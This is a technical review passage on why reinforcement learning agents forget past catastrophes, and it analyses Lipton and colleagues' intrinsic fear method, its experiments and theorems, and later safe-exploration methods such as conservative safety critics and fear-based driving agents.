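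Loss of plasticity, whatever its mechanism, does not explain periodic catastrophes well, because a network that had lost the ability to learn would not recover. The Adventure Seeker networks kept returning to the threshold, and the probability in Pong kept returning to near zero.

### Tests that vary the data

The parking experiments in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of missing data. Three agents learned four parking tasks in sequence, starting with 500,000 steps of perpendicular parking. When the task changed to diagonal parking, PPO and Drama quickly got much worse at the first task. SAC, which has a replay buffer, kept its skill while enough old examples remained in the buffer. It forgot once the buffer filled and new data began to replace them.

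SAC kept learning throughout and lost the skill only when the buffer overflowed and the examples of it ran out. If general instability had caused the loss, the loss would not have depended on the overflow. But the experimenters switched the task themselves, which is a much more abrupt change than an agent makes when it gradually learns to stay away from a ledge. The skill was also parking, not avoiding harm.

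An agent can also cause the shift in its own data, even when no danger is involved. In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020), agents first learned a chain of sub-tasks from demonstrations and then practised by trial and error. They got better at the early sub-tasks and much worse at the later ones. They reached the later ones less often, so most updates concerned the early ones and overwrote what the agents had learned about the rest. Lack of reward doesn't explain the decline, because the later sub-tasks gave far more reward.

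*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018) describes a continuous-control agent that still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps. The researchers suspected forgetting, so they saved the starting state of every episode that ended badly and began some later episodes from those states, which put more catastrophes in the training data. The agent's value function changed noticeably and it moved more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Forgetting may not have been the cause. It is equally possible that the agent crashed less but lost as much reward through caution as it saved, since average reward does not show how often the agent crashed.

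*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks forgot even when their training data came from a fixed distribution. The paper measures forgetting by updating a learner on examples drawn from its own predictions. These examples contain nothing new, so any average change in the predictions counts as lost information. Over ten runs, a DQN on Cart-Pole forgot more while its prediction errors were rising and less once they fell. In other experiments, a moderate amount of forgetting went with the most efficient learning, so suppressing all of it might slow an agent down. The measure covers all of a learner's predictions and does not separate out those about failure.

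The rate of forgetting also depends partly on the design of the network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) reports that networks forget less with activation functions (the function each unit applies to its input) that leave most units' outputs and gradients at or near zero. An update for one state then changes the network's output for fewer other states. Lipton and colleagues had argued that the problem does not depend on the choice of architecture for conventional feedforward networks. Both claims can be true, because these activation functions are unusual.

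### A safety rule that stays the same while the task changes

Newer experiments give agents an explicit safety limit and then change the task. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), a simulated robot arm closes a faucet, pushes a button and closes a drawer, with 2 million steps on each task, and then repeats the sequence. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its goal. At each step, danger is measured as the mug's tilt in degrees, and this rule never changes.

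One of the agents used constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a standard method that limits expected cost. Its violations spiked when the task changed from the faucet to the button, and again when the arm later returned to the button. The first spike could have come from inexperience with a new movement, but by the second the arm had already practised the button task for 2 million steps. The researchers conclude that CPO forgets its safety constraint when the reward changes.

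They also tested Safe EWC, which subtracts the cost from the reward and resists changes to weights that mattered in earlier tasks. It avoided the spikes but completed only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. An arm that seldom finishes its task may have fewer chances to knock over the mug, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from better memory. The results also varied widely across the five runs of each method. CPO's total cost averaged about 69,000, with a standard deviation of about 92,000.

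Resisting changes to the weights was not enough to protect the mug. PPO with the same weight protection but no cost in its reward forgot less of its tasks than plain PPO, but its average cost was higher, about 130,000 against 112,000. Given the spread between runs, the difference in cost may be noise. Nothing in its reward had trained this agent to spare the mug, so it had little safe behaviour to preserve.

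Of these agents, CPO comes closest to having a danger model that keeps learning, because it trains a cost critic alongside its policy. But the spikes are in the mug's actual tilt, so they could have occurred because the critic stopped predicting the cost or because the policy drifted while the critic's predictions remained accurate.

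## Intrinsic fear: a danger model with its own store of failures

Lipton and colleagues propose intrinsic fear as a remedy for periodic catastrophes. It trains a danger model, which they call a fear model, alongside a DQN. The fear model's training examples come from a failure store, a memory reserved for dangerous experience, so the agent's later good behaviour does not dilute them. Lipton and colleagues published the algorithm in 2016 and added two Atari games and a theoretical analysis in a 2018 revision.

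### The algorithm step by step

The algorithm uses two networks, both starting with random weights. The Q-network estimates action values, as in any DQN. The fear model has the same architecture but outputs a single probability. Any other classifier could take its place. Besides the ordinary replay buffer, the algorithm keeps a danger buffer and a safe buffer, which hold states without actions or rewards.

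Each turn goes as follows:

1. The agent takes a random action with a small probability, and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value.
2. The algorithm stores the step (state, action, reward and next state) in the replay buffer.
3. A catastrophe detector checks the new state. If the state is a catastrophe, the algorithm looks back over the episode. It copies the last $k_r$ states before the catastrophe into the danger buffer and all earlier states of the episode into the safe buffer.
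4. The Q-network trains on one random batch from the replay buffer, with a penalty in its targets.
5. The fear model trains on one batch of its own. Half of the batch comes from the danger buffer, with the label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with the label 0.

The number $k_r$ is the fear radius. If an episode ends in a catastrophe after 60 turns and the radius is 5, the last five states go into the danger buffer and the other 55 into the safe buffer. If an episode is shorter than the radius, all its states go into the danger buffer. An episode that ends without a catastrophe adds nothing to either buffer.

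The target in step 4 is the penalised target from the robot example, except that the fear factor $\lambda$ now starts at zero:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda_t F(s'), \qquad \lambda_t = \min\left(\lambda,\ \frac{\lambda\, t}{k_\lambda}\right)$$

where $F(s')$ is the fear model's rating and $t$ counts the turns since training began. The penalty grows in a straight line from zero to full strength over the first $k_\lambda$ turns. This delay makes sense because the fear model's first ratings come from random weights, and a full penalty based on them would teach the agent arbitrary fears.

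### One update with numbers

On Adventure Seeker, Lipton and colleagues set the fear factor to 40 and phased it in over 1,000 turns. Suppose the player steps right from 0.97 to 0.98 for a reward of 0.97, and the Q-network estimates that the best action from 0.98 is worth 94 points. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ordinary target is 0.97 + 0.99 × 94 = 94.03.

If the fear model rates position 0.98 at 0.5, the full penalty is 40 × 0.5 = 20, and the target falls to 74.03. If the player instead steps left to 0.96, where the best action is also worth 94 but the rating is only 0.1, the penalty is 4 and the target is 90.03. The two moves would be equal without fear, but the penalty makes going left better by 16 points. At turn 250, a quarter of the way through the phase-in, the fear factor is 10 and the gap is 4 points.

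The penalty applies at every turn the player spends in a risky place. Since the reward is never more than 1 per turn, the penalty exceeds the reward at any position the model rates above 0.025. A player trained this way will keep well back from the edge, but standing at 0.90 instead of 0.95 gives up only about 5% of the reward.

### Why the fear model should not forget

Lipton and colleagues collect the fear model's examples from the entire training period, and the algorithm never removes a state from the danger buffer. They compare this to how people vividly remember a traumatic event while other memories from the same period fade.

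Keeping every danger state takes little memory because there are few of them. With a radius of 20, an agent that suffers 300 catastrophes stores 6,000 danger states. In Cart-Pole, where each state is four numbers, that is 24,000 numbers. The number of catastrophes doesn't limit the safe buffer in the same way. If an agent survives for a million turns and then fails, almost all of those states go into the safe buffer at once.

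Half-and-half sampling stops this growth from crowding out the failures. With batches of 32, every update contains 16 dangerous examples, however long ago the last catastrophe happened. If the danger buffer holds 6,000 states, each is sampled about once every 375 updates throughout training. This counters interference, because every batch that lowers the ratings of safe states also raises those of dangerous ones. It also keeps the ratio of dangerous to safe examples fixed, so an image that is 100 times more common among dangerous states than safe ones keeps its rating of 0.99.

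Once the agent stops having catastrophes, the two buffers stop changing, and the fear model keeps training on a fixed set of examples. Avoiding danger therefore doesn't remove dangerous examples from its training data.

This protection has two side effects. The first is that the rating no longer estimates the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the robot on the loading platform has 70 states in its danger buffer, 30 of them at tile 8. Its safe buffer has 7,000 states, 700 of them at tile 8. A fall soon followed 30 of the 730 recorded visits to the tile, or about 4%. But tile 8 makes up 43% of the danger buffer and 10% of the safe buffer, so a model trained on equal shares of each rates it at 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.10), or about 0.81. A designer can correct the rating with Bayes' rule, but the algorithm uses the uncorrected rating in the penalty, so the designer has to set the fear factor with that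 in mind.

The other side effect, which any permanent store of failures has, is that labels from clumsy early policies stay in it. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that the fear model's predictions of danger reflect many policies over the course of training.

The design is a good reason to expect the fear model to remember old failures, but Lipton and colleagues do not report how its ratings of those failures change over training. Their results show only how an agent with such a model behaves.

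### How the penalty reaches the Q-network

The Q-network has no such protection, because it still trains on the ordinary replay buffer and the penalty enters its targets only through steps drawn from that buffer. If the buffer keeps only recent steps and the agent stays in the middle of the hill for long enough, no steps near the edge will remain. The fear model would still rate the edge as dangerous, but no target would include that rating, so the Q-network's value for going right near the edge could drift upwards.

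The fear model helps when the agent drifts back toward danger. It penalizes each step into the danger zone, even if the player then turns round unharmed, whereas the Q-network alone would receive no penalty until the player fell. Lipton and colleagues describe this as letting an unstable policy come close to catastrophe, but not too close, and correct itself without repeating the catastrophe.

The correction is slow because, with a trailing window of a million steps and batches of 32, training draws any particular new step only about once every 31,000 turns. The agent has to enter the danger zone and survive many times before the penalties change its behaviour. This works only if the zone is wide enough for the agent to get out of it, and in Cart-Pole a radius of 5 was too small.

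### Results on the two small games

For Adventure Seeker and Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues gave the DQN with intrinsic fear the same network as the plain DQN.

In Adventure Seeker a player can escape with only a few turns' notice, so the experiments used a radius of 5. A player who walks steadily right covers about 0.05 in five turns, so the danger states from such a walk lie roughly between 0.95 and the edge. Every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game, while the plain DQNs kept falling at a constant rate. If each run ended in at most one fall, the fear model learned from no more than about 70 danger states.

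Cart-Pole needed a radius of 20. When Lipton and colleagues first tried a shorter one, results varied widely between training runs. Some agents survived for millions of steps while others had many catastrophes. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a non-zero rating to exactly the last five states before a catastrophe, when the pole could no longer be saved. In the better runs, it often gave ratings between 0.1 and 0.5. They suspect that this gradation between mild and certain danger gives the Q-network a more useful signal.

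This is their only reported look inside the fear model, and it revealed a fault unrelated to forgetting. In the bad runs, the model recognised the danger states it had learned, but those states came too late to be useful.

Part of the gradation may come from the labelling. With a radius of 20, an early episode that lasts 15 turns puts all its states into the danger buffer, including the starting position with the pole upright. Longer episodes put similar starting positions into the safe buffer, so the model learns to give them an intermediate rating. If this is right, the mild fear that seemed to help came partly from labels that overstated the danger, and the danger buffer keeps those labels permanently.

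### Results on Atari games

The Atari experiments used a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5, and counted each lost life as a catastrophe. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than plain DQNs on all three games, but what this implies about danger differs by game.

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only by reaching the other side. Over a few thousand episodes, the plain DQN never scored, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. Forgetting cannot explain the plain DQN's failure, because it never learned to cross. Intrinsic fear helped here because the penalty gave the agent something to learn from before its first successful crossing. Lipton and colleagues describe this as a second purpose of the method: speeding up learning by steering the agent away from places known to be bad.

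In Asteroids, where the player shoots rocks and must not collide with them, the agent with intrinsic fear also did clearly better than the DQN.

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots fish for points and dies by hitting a fish or running out of oxygen. Intrinsic fear raised the reward considerably but left the catastrophe rate about the same. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have reached a way of playing in which losing lives to score points is worthwhile.

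The size of the penalty makes this plausible. An agent that passes through five danger states on its way to losing a life loses at most 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 points in penalties. If a fish counts as one point in training, three extra fish make up for that. Losing one of the first two lives does not end the game, so the agent gives up little future reward. An agent will accept a penalty if the reward is high enough. On Adventure Seeker, where the penalty was up to 40 points and the reward at most 1, the agent stopped falling.

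The Seaquest result is therefore a reason not to treat the method's higher scores as evidence of safety. It may also be unrelated to memory, since an agent will take a risk it finds worthwhile even if its fear model retains every past death.

### Would more replay have been enough?

Lipton and colleagues also tried showing the Q-network past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, which should help if agents fall again because old falls have become scarce in the training data. This did no better than the plain DQN, and they infer that the notion of a danger zone seems to be necessary. They do not report how strongly their sampling favoured the catastrophes.

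There is a good argument for their inference. Replaying a fall teaches the Q-network only about the last step, because the target for the step before it is computed as if the robot will turn back at tile 9. The robot's safety then depends on the network's estimates at that one tile, where a small error is enough to cause a fall. A danger zone penalizes several states before the edge, so the estimates have to be wrong in more than one place for the robot to fall.

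But intrinsic fear changes more than the shape of the penalty. It also adds a large new penalty to the agent's objective and trains a separate network on examples kept in their own store. The replay experiment had none of these features, so its failure doesn't show that the danger zone is the feature that matters. A DQN with a fixed, hand-written penalty near the edge would be a better comparison. If it did as well as intrinsic fear, the learned model and its store would be unnecessary on these games.

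Policy churn also suggests another explanation for the success on Adventure Seeker. Churn flips close choices most easily, and in the worked update intrinsic fear turned a tie into a gap of 16 points. The falls may have stopped mainly because the penalty made the right choice more robust to noisy updates, and memory of old falls may have played only a small part.

The navigation agent in *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* had a hand-written danger zone. To keep it away from obstacles such as the boundary of the arena, its designers marked out regions where it lost 0.01 points for passing over them, while it lost a full point for a crash. The agent still crashed periodically, so a zone with a weak penalty was not enough. Some of those crashes may have been with a second, randomly moving vehicle, which no fixed region could cover.

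*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) reports that changing how an agent replays past experience can prevent forgetting without a danger model. Its agents had to get through an obstacle course with spikes that reduced their reward. Agents trained with ordinary replay learned to finish the course but lost the skill as training continued, as did agents trained with prioritised replay, which favours steps with large prediction errors. An agent that drew part of its training data from separate stores for chosen events kept the skill. The paper's hypothesis is that the other agents overfitted to the start of the course, where they were busy avoiding the nearby spikes.

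That agent was at risk of losing the way to the goal. It still remembered the spikes, and if the hypothesis is right, it had learned about them too well. The result therefore doesn't refute Lipton and colleagues on their own games, but it does show that the failure of one replay scheme is weak evidence about the others. Their claim that a danger zone is necessary is best read as applying only to two toy problems and an unspecified sampling rule.

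### What the method requires

Intrinsic fear doesn't require the designer to know in advance which states are dangerous or how the environment works, but it does require a detector that recognises a catastrophe once it has happened. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an impact sensor in a car. Harm that the detector misses never reaches the danger buffer. If the same episode later ends in a catastrophe that the detector does recognise, the states before the missed harm go into the safe buffer. Because the buffer never discards anything, the fear model keeps training on those states as examples of safety.

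The agent must also suffer some catastrophes before the fear model can learn anything. Saunders and colleagues point out that ordinary agents avoid only the catastrophic actions they have already tried, so they cannot learn a task with no catastrophes at all. Intrinsic fear has the same limit. It can help the agent learn more from the first few catastrophes, but that matters little if even one is unacceptable. In Cart-Pole, the model may need examples of all four kinds of failure.

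The penalty also changes the task. If good policies never come near a catastrophe, as Lipton and colleagues assume, the penalty reduces the best policy's return only slightly, and their theorems make this precise. The reduction could be much larger for a robot whose parcels lie beside the ledge.

Lipton and colleagues never tested a fear model trained on a trailing window or on uniform draws from all past states, so we don't know how much the danger buffer contributed. This is the most important gap for the question of whether danger models forget. A fear model with an ordinary buffer might have forgotten the edge and let the falls return, or it might have done just as well, because the agents' early falls were still in memory when the experiment ended.

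### Later agents with a fear signal

Later designs use a fear signal more often than a permanent store of failures. The source of that signal's training data differs between designs and determines whether the signal can fade as the agent becomes more cautious.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, cite intrinsic fear and build a memory of unsafe states for an agent with a cost critic. Their method, MICE, has no classifier to train. It compresses each state with a fixed random projection, finds the most similar unsafe states in memory and adds up their similarities. For two compressed states at distance $l$, the similarity is

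$$K = \frac{\xi}{l^2 + \xi}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

so an exact match scores 1, a distance of 0.1 scores about 0.09 and a distance of 1 scores about 0.001. The square root of the total, once normalised, becomes an extra cost that raises the critic's estimate near old accidents.

A fixed projection has no weights for new training to overwrite, so this signal cannot suffer catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense. But the memory holds only the unsafe states that the previous version of the policy visited. Gao and colleagues do this to keep the memory relevant to the current policy, which can change only a little at each update. If the previous version had no accidents, the memory is no help to the next one. The weight on the extra cost also shrinks as updates accumulate, because the formula multiplies it by a growing power of the discount factor to make the estimates converge. Lipton and colleagues'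 penalty instead grows to full strength and stays there.

Gao and colleagues compared the estimates of two standard methods' cost critics with the costs the agents actually incurred, averaged over 1,000 episodes, and found the estimates consistently too low. They attribute this to the agent's preference for actions with low estimated costs, which favours actions whose costs are underestimated. Their measurement is direct evidence that a danger model can underestimate danger during training, though they were not trying to fix forgetting and propose a cause other than missing data. MICE reduced the violations while earning rewards comparable to those of the standard methods.

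Several driving agents use fear in a looser sense. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGE, which computes fear as a weighted sum of the predicted chance of a safety violation and the model's uncertainty. Both come from a world model, a set of networks that predict the next state and its cost. Like Lipton and colleagues' algorithm, SAGE subtracts a multiple of the fear from the Q-learning target. When fear exceeds a threshold, an expert (a person, a set of rules or another policy) takes over driving.

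SAGE trains its world model on the ordinary replay buffer, an arrangement intrinsic fear was designed to avoid. The expert's rescues also go into that buffer, so a good expert, like the walking robot's shield, makes dangerous situations look safe in the data. The threshold also rises as situations become familiar, so the system allows more fear while its fear estimates may be falling.

The uncertainty term could compensate, since uncertainty should be high for a rare hazard that the model has forgotten. But SAGE averages the spread that each network predicts and ignores disagreement between the networks. This spread mostly reflects noise in the data and need not rise for a hazard that has dropped out of the buffer. Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations in simulated routes, logged traffic, scenes with hidden pedestrians and tests on a real robot. These results are for the whole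 system, including its expert, and don't isolate the fear signal's accuracy on old hazards. *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation*, by Hu, Mo and colleagues, describes an earlier system for ground vehicles that also balanced fear against curiosity.

Training against an adversary can also keep danger in the data, without a store of failures. *Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an older driving agent, FNI-RL, in which one learner maximises its reward under a limit on total fear while a second learner tries to maximise that fear. As long as the adversary succeeds, frightening situations keep occurring, however careful the driver becomes. *Brain-SAD* criticises FNI-RL for basing fear on the current state and not on what an action will lead to, so that similar states bring similar fear even when the surrounding traffic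 is about to behave differently. Rong and colleagues' own system predicts how nearby vehicles will move over the next few steps and uses the resulting fear to choose between a policy for normal driving and one for emergencies. Lipton and colleagues' penalty falls between the two, because it rates the state that an action leads to but only covers danger within the fear radius.

A fear signal can also come from examples that the agent never experienced. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, take the idea from children who learn fears from their parents. Their agent has to reach a goal in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene where stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty. They staged 38 short sequences of an agent approaching the road within three actions and 38 of it moving elsewhere, and trained a network with an external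 memory to tell the two kinds apart. The agent then received a penalty whenever its last few camera images resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough to pass a threshold.

The training set comes from the staged sequences and not from the agent's own deaths, so it cannot run out of examples when the agent learns to avoid the danger. The agent doesn't need to have accidents first, but someone must know beforehand what the danger looks like. Sanchez and colleagues trained each agent with PPO for 1,000 episodes of at most 150 steps and averaged the results over five runs.

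| Agent | Average episode length | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | 0.001 |

At the two lower thresholds the agents survived somewhat longer than plain PPO, but they almost never reached the goal. Earlier methods that start from a known good policy score about 0.77 on the same task. Sanchez and colleagues describe their agent as able to solve such environments, but its averages support only a modest gain in avoidance from very few examples. At the strictest threshold, however, episodes were slightly shorter than without fear.

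The agent that feared single images died soonest. Its fear signal never switched off, so it received a small penalty at every step, and ending the episode early minimized the total. The same could happen with intrinsic fear, even with a fear model that forgets nothing, if the model rated every state as dangerous and the penalties exceeded the rewards.

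## What the intrinsic-fear theorems prove

Lipton and colleagues never measured whether their fear model still detects old failures, so any guarantee has to come from the two theorems in the 2018 version of their paper. Theorem 1 bounds the reward lost to the fear penalty when the danger model is accurate. Theorem 2 adds the loss from learning that model from a limited number of examples. Both compare the best possible policies, and neither describes how a network changes during training.

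### Theorem 1: the cost of the penalty

Write $\eta(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy $\pi$, which is its discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. A policy that earns 1 point on every turn has an average return of 1. With the fear penalty, the agent instead maximises

$$\eta_F(\pi) = \eta(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[F]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[F]$ is the average danger rating of the states that $\pi$ visits. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy without the penalty and $\pi_F$ the best policy with it. Suppose $\pi^*$ spends at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its time in the danger zone, and the danger model's ratings lie between 0 and 1 inside the zone and equal 0 outside it. Then

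$$\eta(\pi_F) \ \ge\ \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$$

The proof takes three steps:

1. Run $\pi^*$ with the penalty switched on. It pays at most $\lambda$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of its turns, so $\eta_F(\pi^*) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda\varepsilon$.
2. $\pi_F$ is the best policy under the penalty, so $\eta_F(\pi_F) \ge \eta_F(\pi^*)$.
3. The penalty only ever subtracts, so $\eta(\pi_F) \ge \eta_F(\pi_F)$. Chaining the three inequalities gives the result.

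An earlier version of the theorem covered only the case where the best policy never enters the zone. In that case $\varepsilon$ is 0 and the penalty causes no loss of return.

With the fear factor of 0.5 from the Atari games, a best policy that spends 1% of its time in the zone loses at most 0.005 points per turn. With the factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker, the same 1% allows a loss of up to 0.4 points per turn. Guaranteeing a loss under 0.01 would then require $\varepsilon$ below 0.00025, or less than one turn in 4,000.

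Adventure Seeker is far from this case. The reward is highest next to the edge, so the best player hovers just above 0.95, where the danger zone begins, and spends at least half its time in the zone. The theorem then allows a loss of about 20 points per turn in a game where the reward never exceeds 1. Read literally, the definition of danger also makes the whole hill a danger zone, because the random noise has no upper limit and a player at any position could in principle fall on the next turn.

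The actual loss is much smaller, and the same proof can show this, because its three steps don't require the comparison policy to be optimal. A player who hovers around 0.85 almost never drifts up to 0.95, so it incurs almost no penalty and earns about 0.85 per turn. The best penalised policy must do at least as well, so it loses at most about 0.10 points per turn. Intrinsic fear lowers the score only slightly in this game because a nearly optimal policy stays out of the zone, even though the optimal one does not.

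### Visits to the danger zone

Theorem 1 concerns reward, but a related argument covers visits to the danger zone. Lipton and colleagues do not make it, though it needs only two inequalities. Suppose the danger model is exact, with a rating of 1 in the zone and 0 elsewhere, and let $p(\pi)$ be the share of time that $\pi$ spends there. Because $\pi_F$ is best with the penalty and $\pi^*$ is best without it,

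$$\eta(\pi_F) - \lambda p(\pi_F) \ge \eta(\pi^*) - \lambda p(\pi^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \eta(\pi^*) \ge \eta(\pi_F)$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives $p(\pi_F) \le p(\pi^*)$. The best penalised policy therefore visits the zone no more often than the best ordinary policy does.

An agent that visits the danger zone less often does not necessarily have fewer catastrophes. For example, a robot that works near the ledge for ten turns and leaves safely visits the zone more often than one that walks straight through it and falls.

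The bigger limitation is that the inequality compares two finished policies. The best ordinary policy in Adventure Seeker hardly ever falls, and the inequality doesn't cover the worse policies that the plain DQNs passed through during training.

### Theorem 2: learning the danger model from N examples

In practice the agent has a learned model $\hat F$ in place of the exact $F$. Let $\mathrm{err}(\pi)$ be the average gap between the two over the states that $\pi$ visits. For any one policy, replacing $F$ with $\hat F$ changes the penalised average return by at most $\lambda\,\mathrm{err}(\pi)$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned model, it follows that

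$$\eta_F(\pi_F) - \eta_F(\hat\pi) \ \le\ \lambda\,\big[\mathrm{err}(\pi_F) + \mathrm{err}(\hat\pi)\big]$$

In its full form, Theorem 2 also lets the agent plan with a smaller discount factor $\gamma_{plan}$, so that the model's errors accumulate over fewer steps. The error term in the total return includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma_{plan})$, which is 100 at 0.99 but only 10 at 0.9. A smaller discount factor also makes the agent give less weight to later rewards. Lipton and colleagues conclude that the full horizon is better when the danger model is accurate, but that a shorter one can be justified when the model is poor.

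The number of examples $N$ enters through the model's error. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{err} \ \le\ 3200\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the set of rules the model can represent. VC dimension measures how flexible such a set is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way.

Rules of the form "every position above some threshold is dangerous" have VC dimension 1, because they can label any single point either way but cannot label the lower of two points dangerous and the higher one safe. In Adventure Seeker both edges are dangerous, so the rule needs two thresholds, which raises the VC dimension to 2.

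### How many examples the bound needs

The error is between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information. With $d = 2$ and 95% confidence, the bound falls below 1 only after about 16,000 examples, and a useful bound needs many more. At a fear factor of 40, an average error of 0.025 can lower the score by 1 point per turn, which is the most a player in Adventure Seeker can earn.

The formula also applies to a different kind of learner from the fear model. It has the form of a result by Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, whose learner takes a majority vote among many classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data. The fear model is a single network. As Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024) explain in *Majority-of-Three*, a learner that always picks one rule from the set cannot achieve a bound of this form in general. An older bound, which Hanneke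 also gives, does cover any single rule that fits all its training examples:

$$\mathrm{err} \ \le\ \frac{2}{N}\left(d\log_2\frac{2eN}{d} + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

It contains an extra logarithm, but its constant is 2 instead of 3,200. The next table gives the number of examples each bound needs to guarantee an error of at most 0.025 with 95% confidence.

| Danger rule | VC dimension | Theorem 2's formula | Older bound |
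|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on a line | 1 | 510,000 | 1,500 |
| Two thresholds on a line | 2 | 640,000 | 2,500 |
| A linear rule on Cart-Pole's four numbers | 5 | 1,000,000 | 5,400 |
| A network, if its VC dimension is 769 | 769 | 99,000,000 | 760,000 |

The last row uses the number of weights in a Cart-Pole network with 128 hidden units as a rough estimate of its VC dimension, which could be higher. The newer formula exceeds the older one only when $N$ has hundreds of digits. Fixing the mismatch between the theorem and the fear model is therefore easy, and it makes the guarantee stronger at any realistic $N$.

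Both bounds also require that some rule in the set labels every example correctly, and this assumption is harder to repair. Intrinsic fear can give the same state both labels, and then no rule can fit every example. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) gives the rates for this case. The required number of examples grows with the inverse square of the error, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples instead of about twice as many.

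### Whose visits the error counts

The bound on $\mathrm{err}$ also assumes that the $N$ examples are drawn independently from the visitation distribution of the policy in question. Intrinsic fear's half-and-half batches come from buffers that many earlier policies filled, and those buffers contain runs of neighbouring states, which are not independent.

The algorithm's sampling is better for safety than the theorem's. A model that is wrong on 1% of an equal mix of danger and safe examples misses at most 2% of the danger examples, but one that is wrong on 1% of a careful policy's own visits may miss every danger. At the late Pong rate of one catastrophe in 100,000 observations, a model that labeled every state safe would be nearly perfect by Theorem 2's measure of error.

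If the best ordinary policy already avoids danger, an agent that could find that policy and keep to it would lose almost nothing without a danger model. The DQNs needed one because they could not keep to a good policy. The theorems show that the penalty does little harm under their assumptions, but the evidence that it helps comes from the experiments.

An appendix deals with part of the mismatch. A danger model trained on the visits of one policy goes on to guide the next policy, which may go elsewhere. Lipton and colleagues write $\omega_t(s)$ for how often the policy at update $t$ visits state $s$, and they add a term to the bound:

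$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\gamma_{plan}}\int \big|\,\omega_{t+1}(s) - \omega_t(s)\,\big|\,ds$$

Suppose the robot on the loading platform shifts 1% of its time from the middle tiles to the edge. The integral counts both the 1% lost from the middle and the 1% gained at the edge, which gives 0.02. With a fear factor of 40 and a discount factor of 0.99, the extra term is 80 points. A robot that earned 1 point on every turn forever would have a total return of 100, so a 1% change in behaviour weakens the guarantee by 80% of that return.

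A return to the edge after a long absence is also when forgetting causes harm. Lipton and colleagues argue that the term shrinks in practice, because successive danger models and the policies they produce become more alike as learning proceeds. That is plausible for policies that are exactly optimal under each model, but much less so for DQNs, given their policy churn.

Neither theorem bounds the number of catastrophes, even with the appendix, and neither rules out forgetting in the Q-network or the danger model.

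### Later theory on catastrophes during training

Later work has proved limits on failures during training, although each result replaces the problem of forgetting with an assumption.

The closest to intrinsic fear is a method by Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*. It trains a cost critic to overestimate the chance of failure on purpose, rejects actions that the critic rates above a threshold, and allows only a small change to the policy at each update. Their theorem covers every update. With high probability, the new policy's chance of failure in an episode is at most

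$$\chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\sqrt{2\tau}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\chi$ is the failure rate the designer allows, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates danger, $\tau$ limits the size of each policy change, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest amount by which the new policy's choices change the expected cost in any state.

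Forgetting would enter this formula through $\Delta$. A critic that had forgotten a danger would underestimate it, which could make $\Delta$ negative and raise the bound. At a discount factor of 0.99, an average underestimate of 0.005 adds 0.5 to the bound on the chance of failure. The last term is also large, at about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$ when $\tau = 0.01$.

Even when the bound is tight, it limits the failure rate per episode, not the total number of failures, so an allowed rate of 0.01 permits one failure every 100 episodes indefinitely. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that their method cut the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods in five simulated control domains.

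*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) proves that a cost critic can keep an agent out of dead ends, which are states from which failure is unavoidable. If failure follows a dead end within $H$ steps, an action that leads there has a discounted cost of at least $\gamma^H$, while a safe action costs 0 if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 5$, blocking every action rated 0.59 or higher separates the two. The critic estimates cost under the safest possible behaviour, so the correct ratings don't depend on the agent's skill. However, the proof assumes that the critic's ratings are correct. If its rating for a dead end had faded from 0.59 to 0.5, it would let the agent in.

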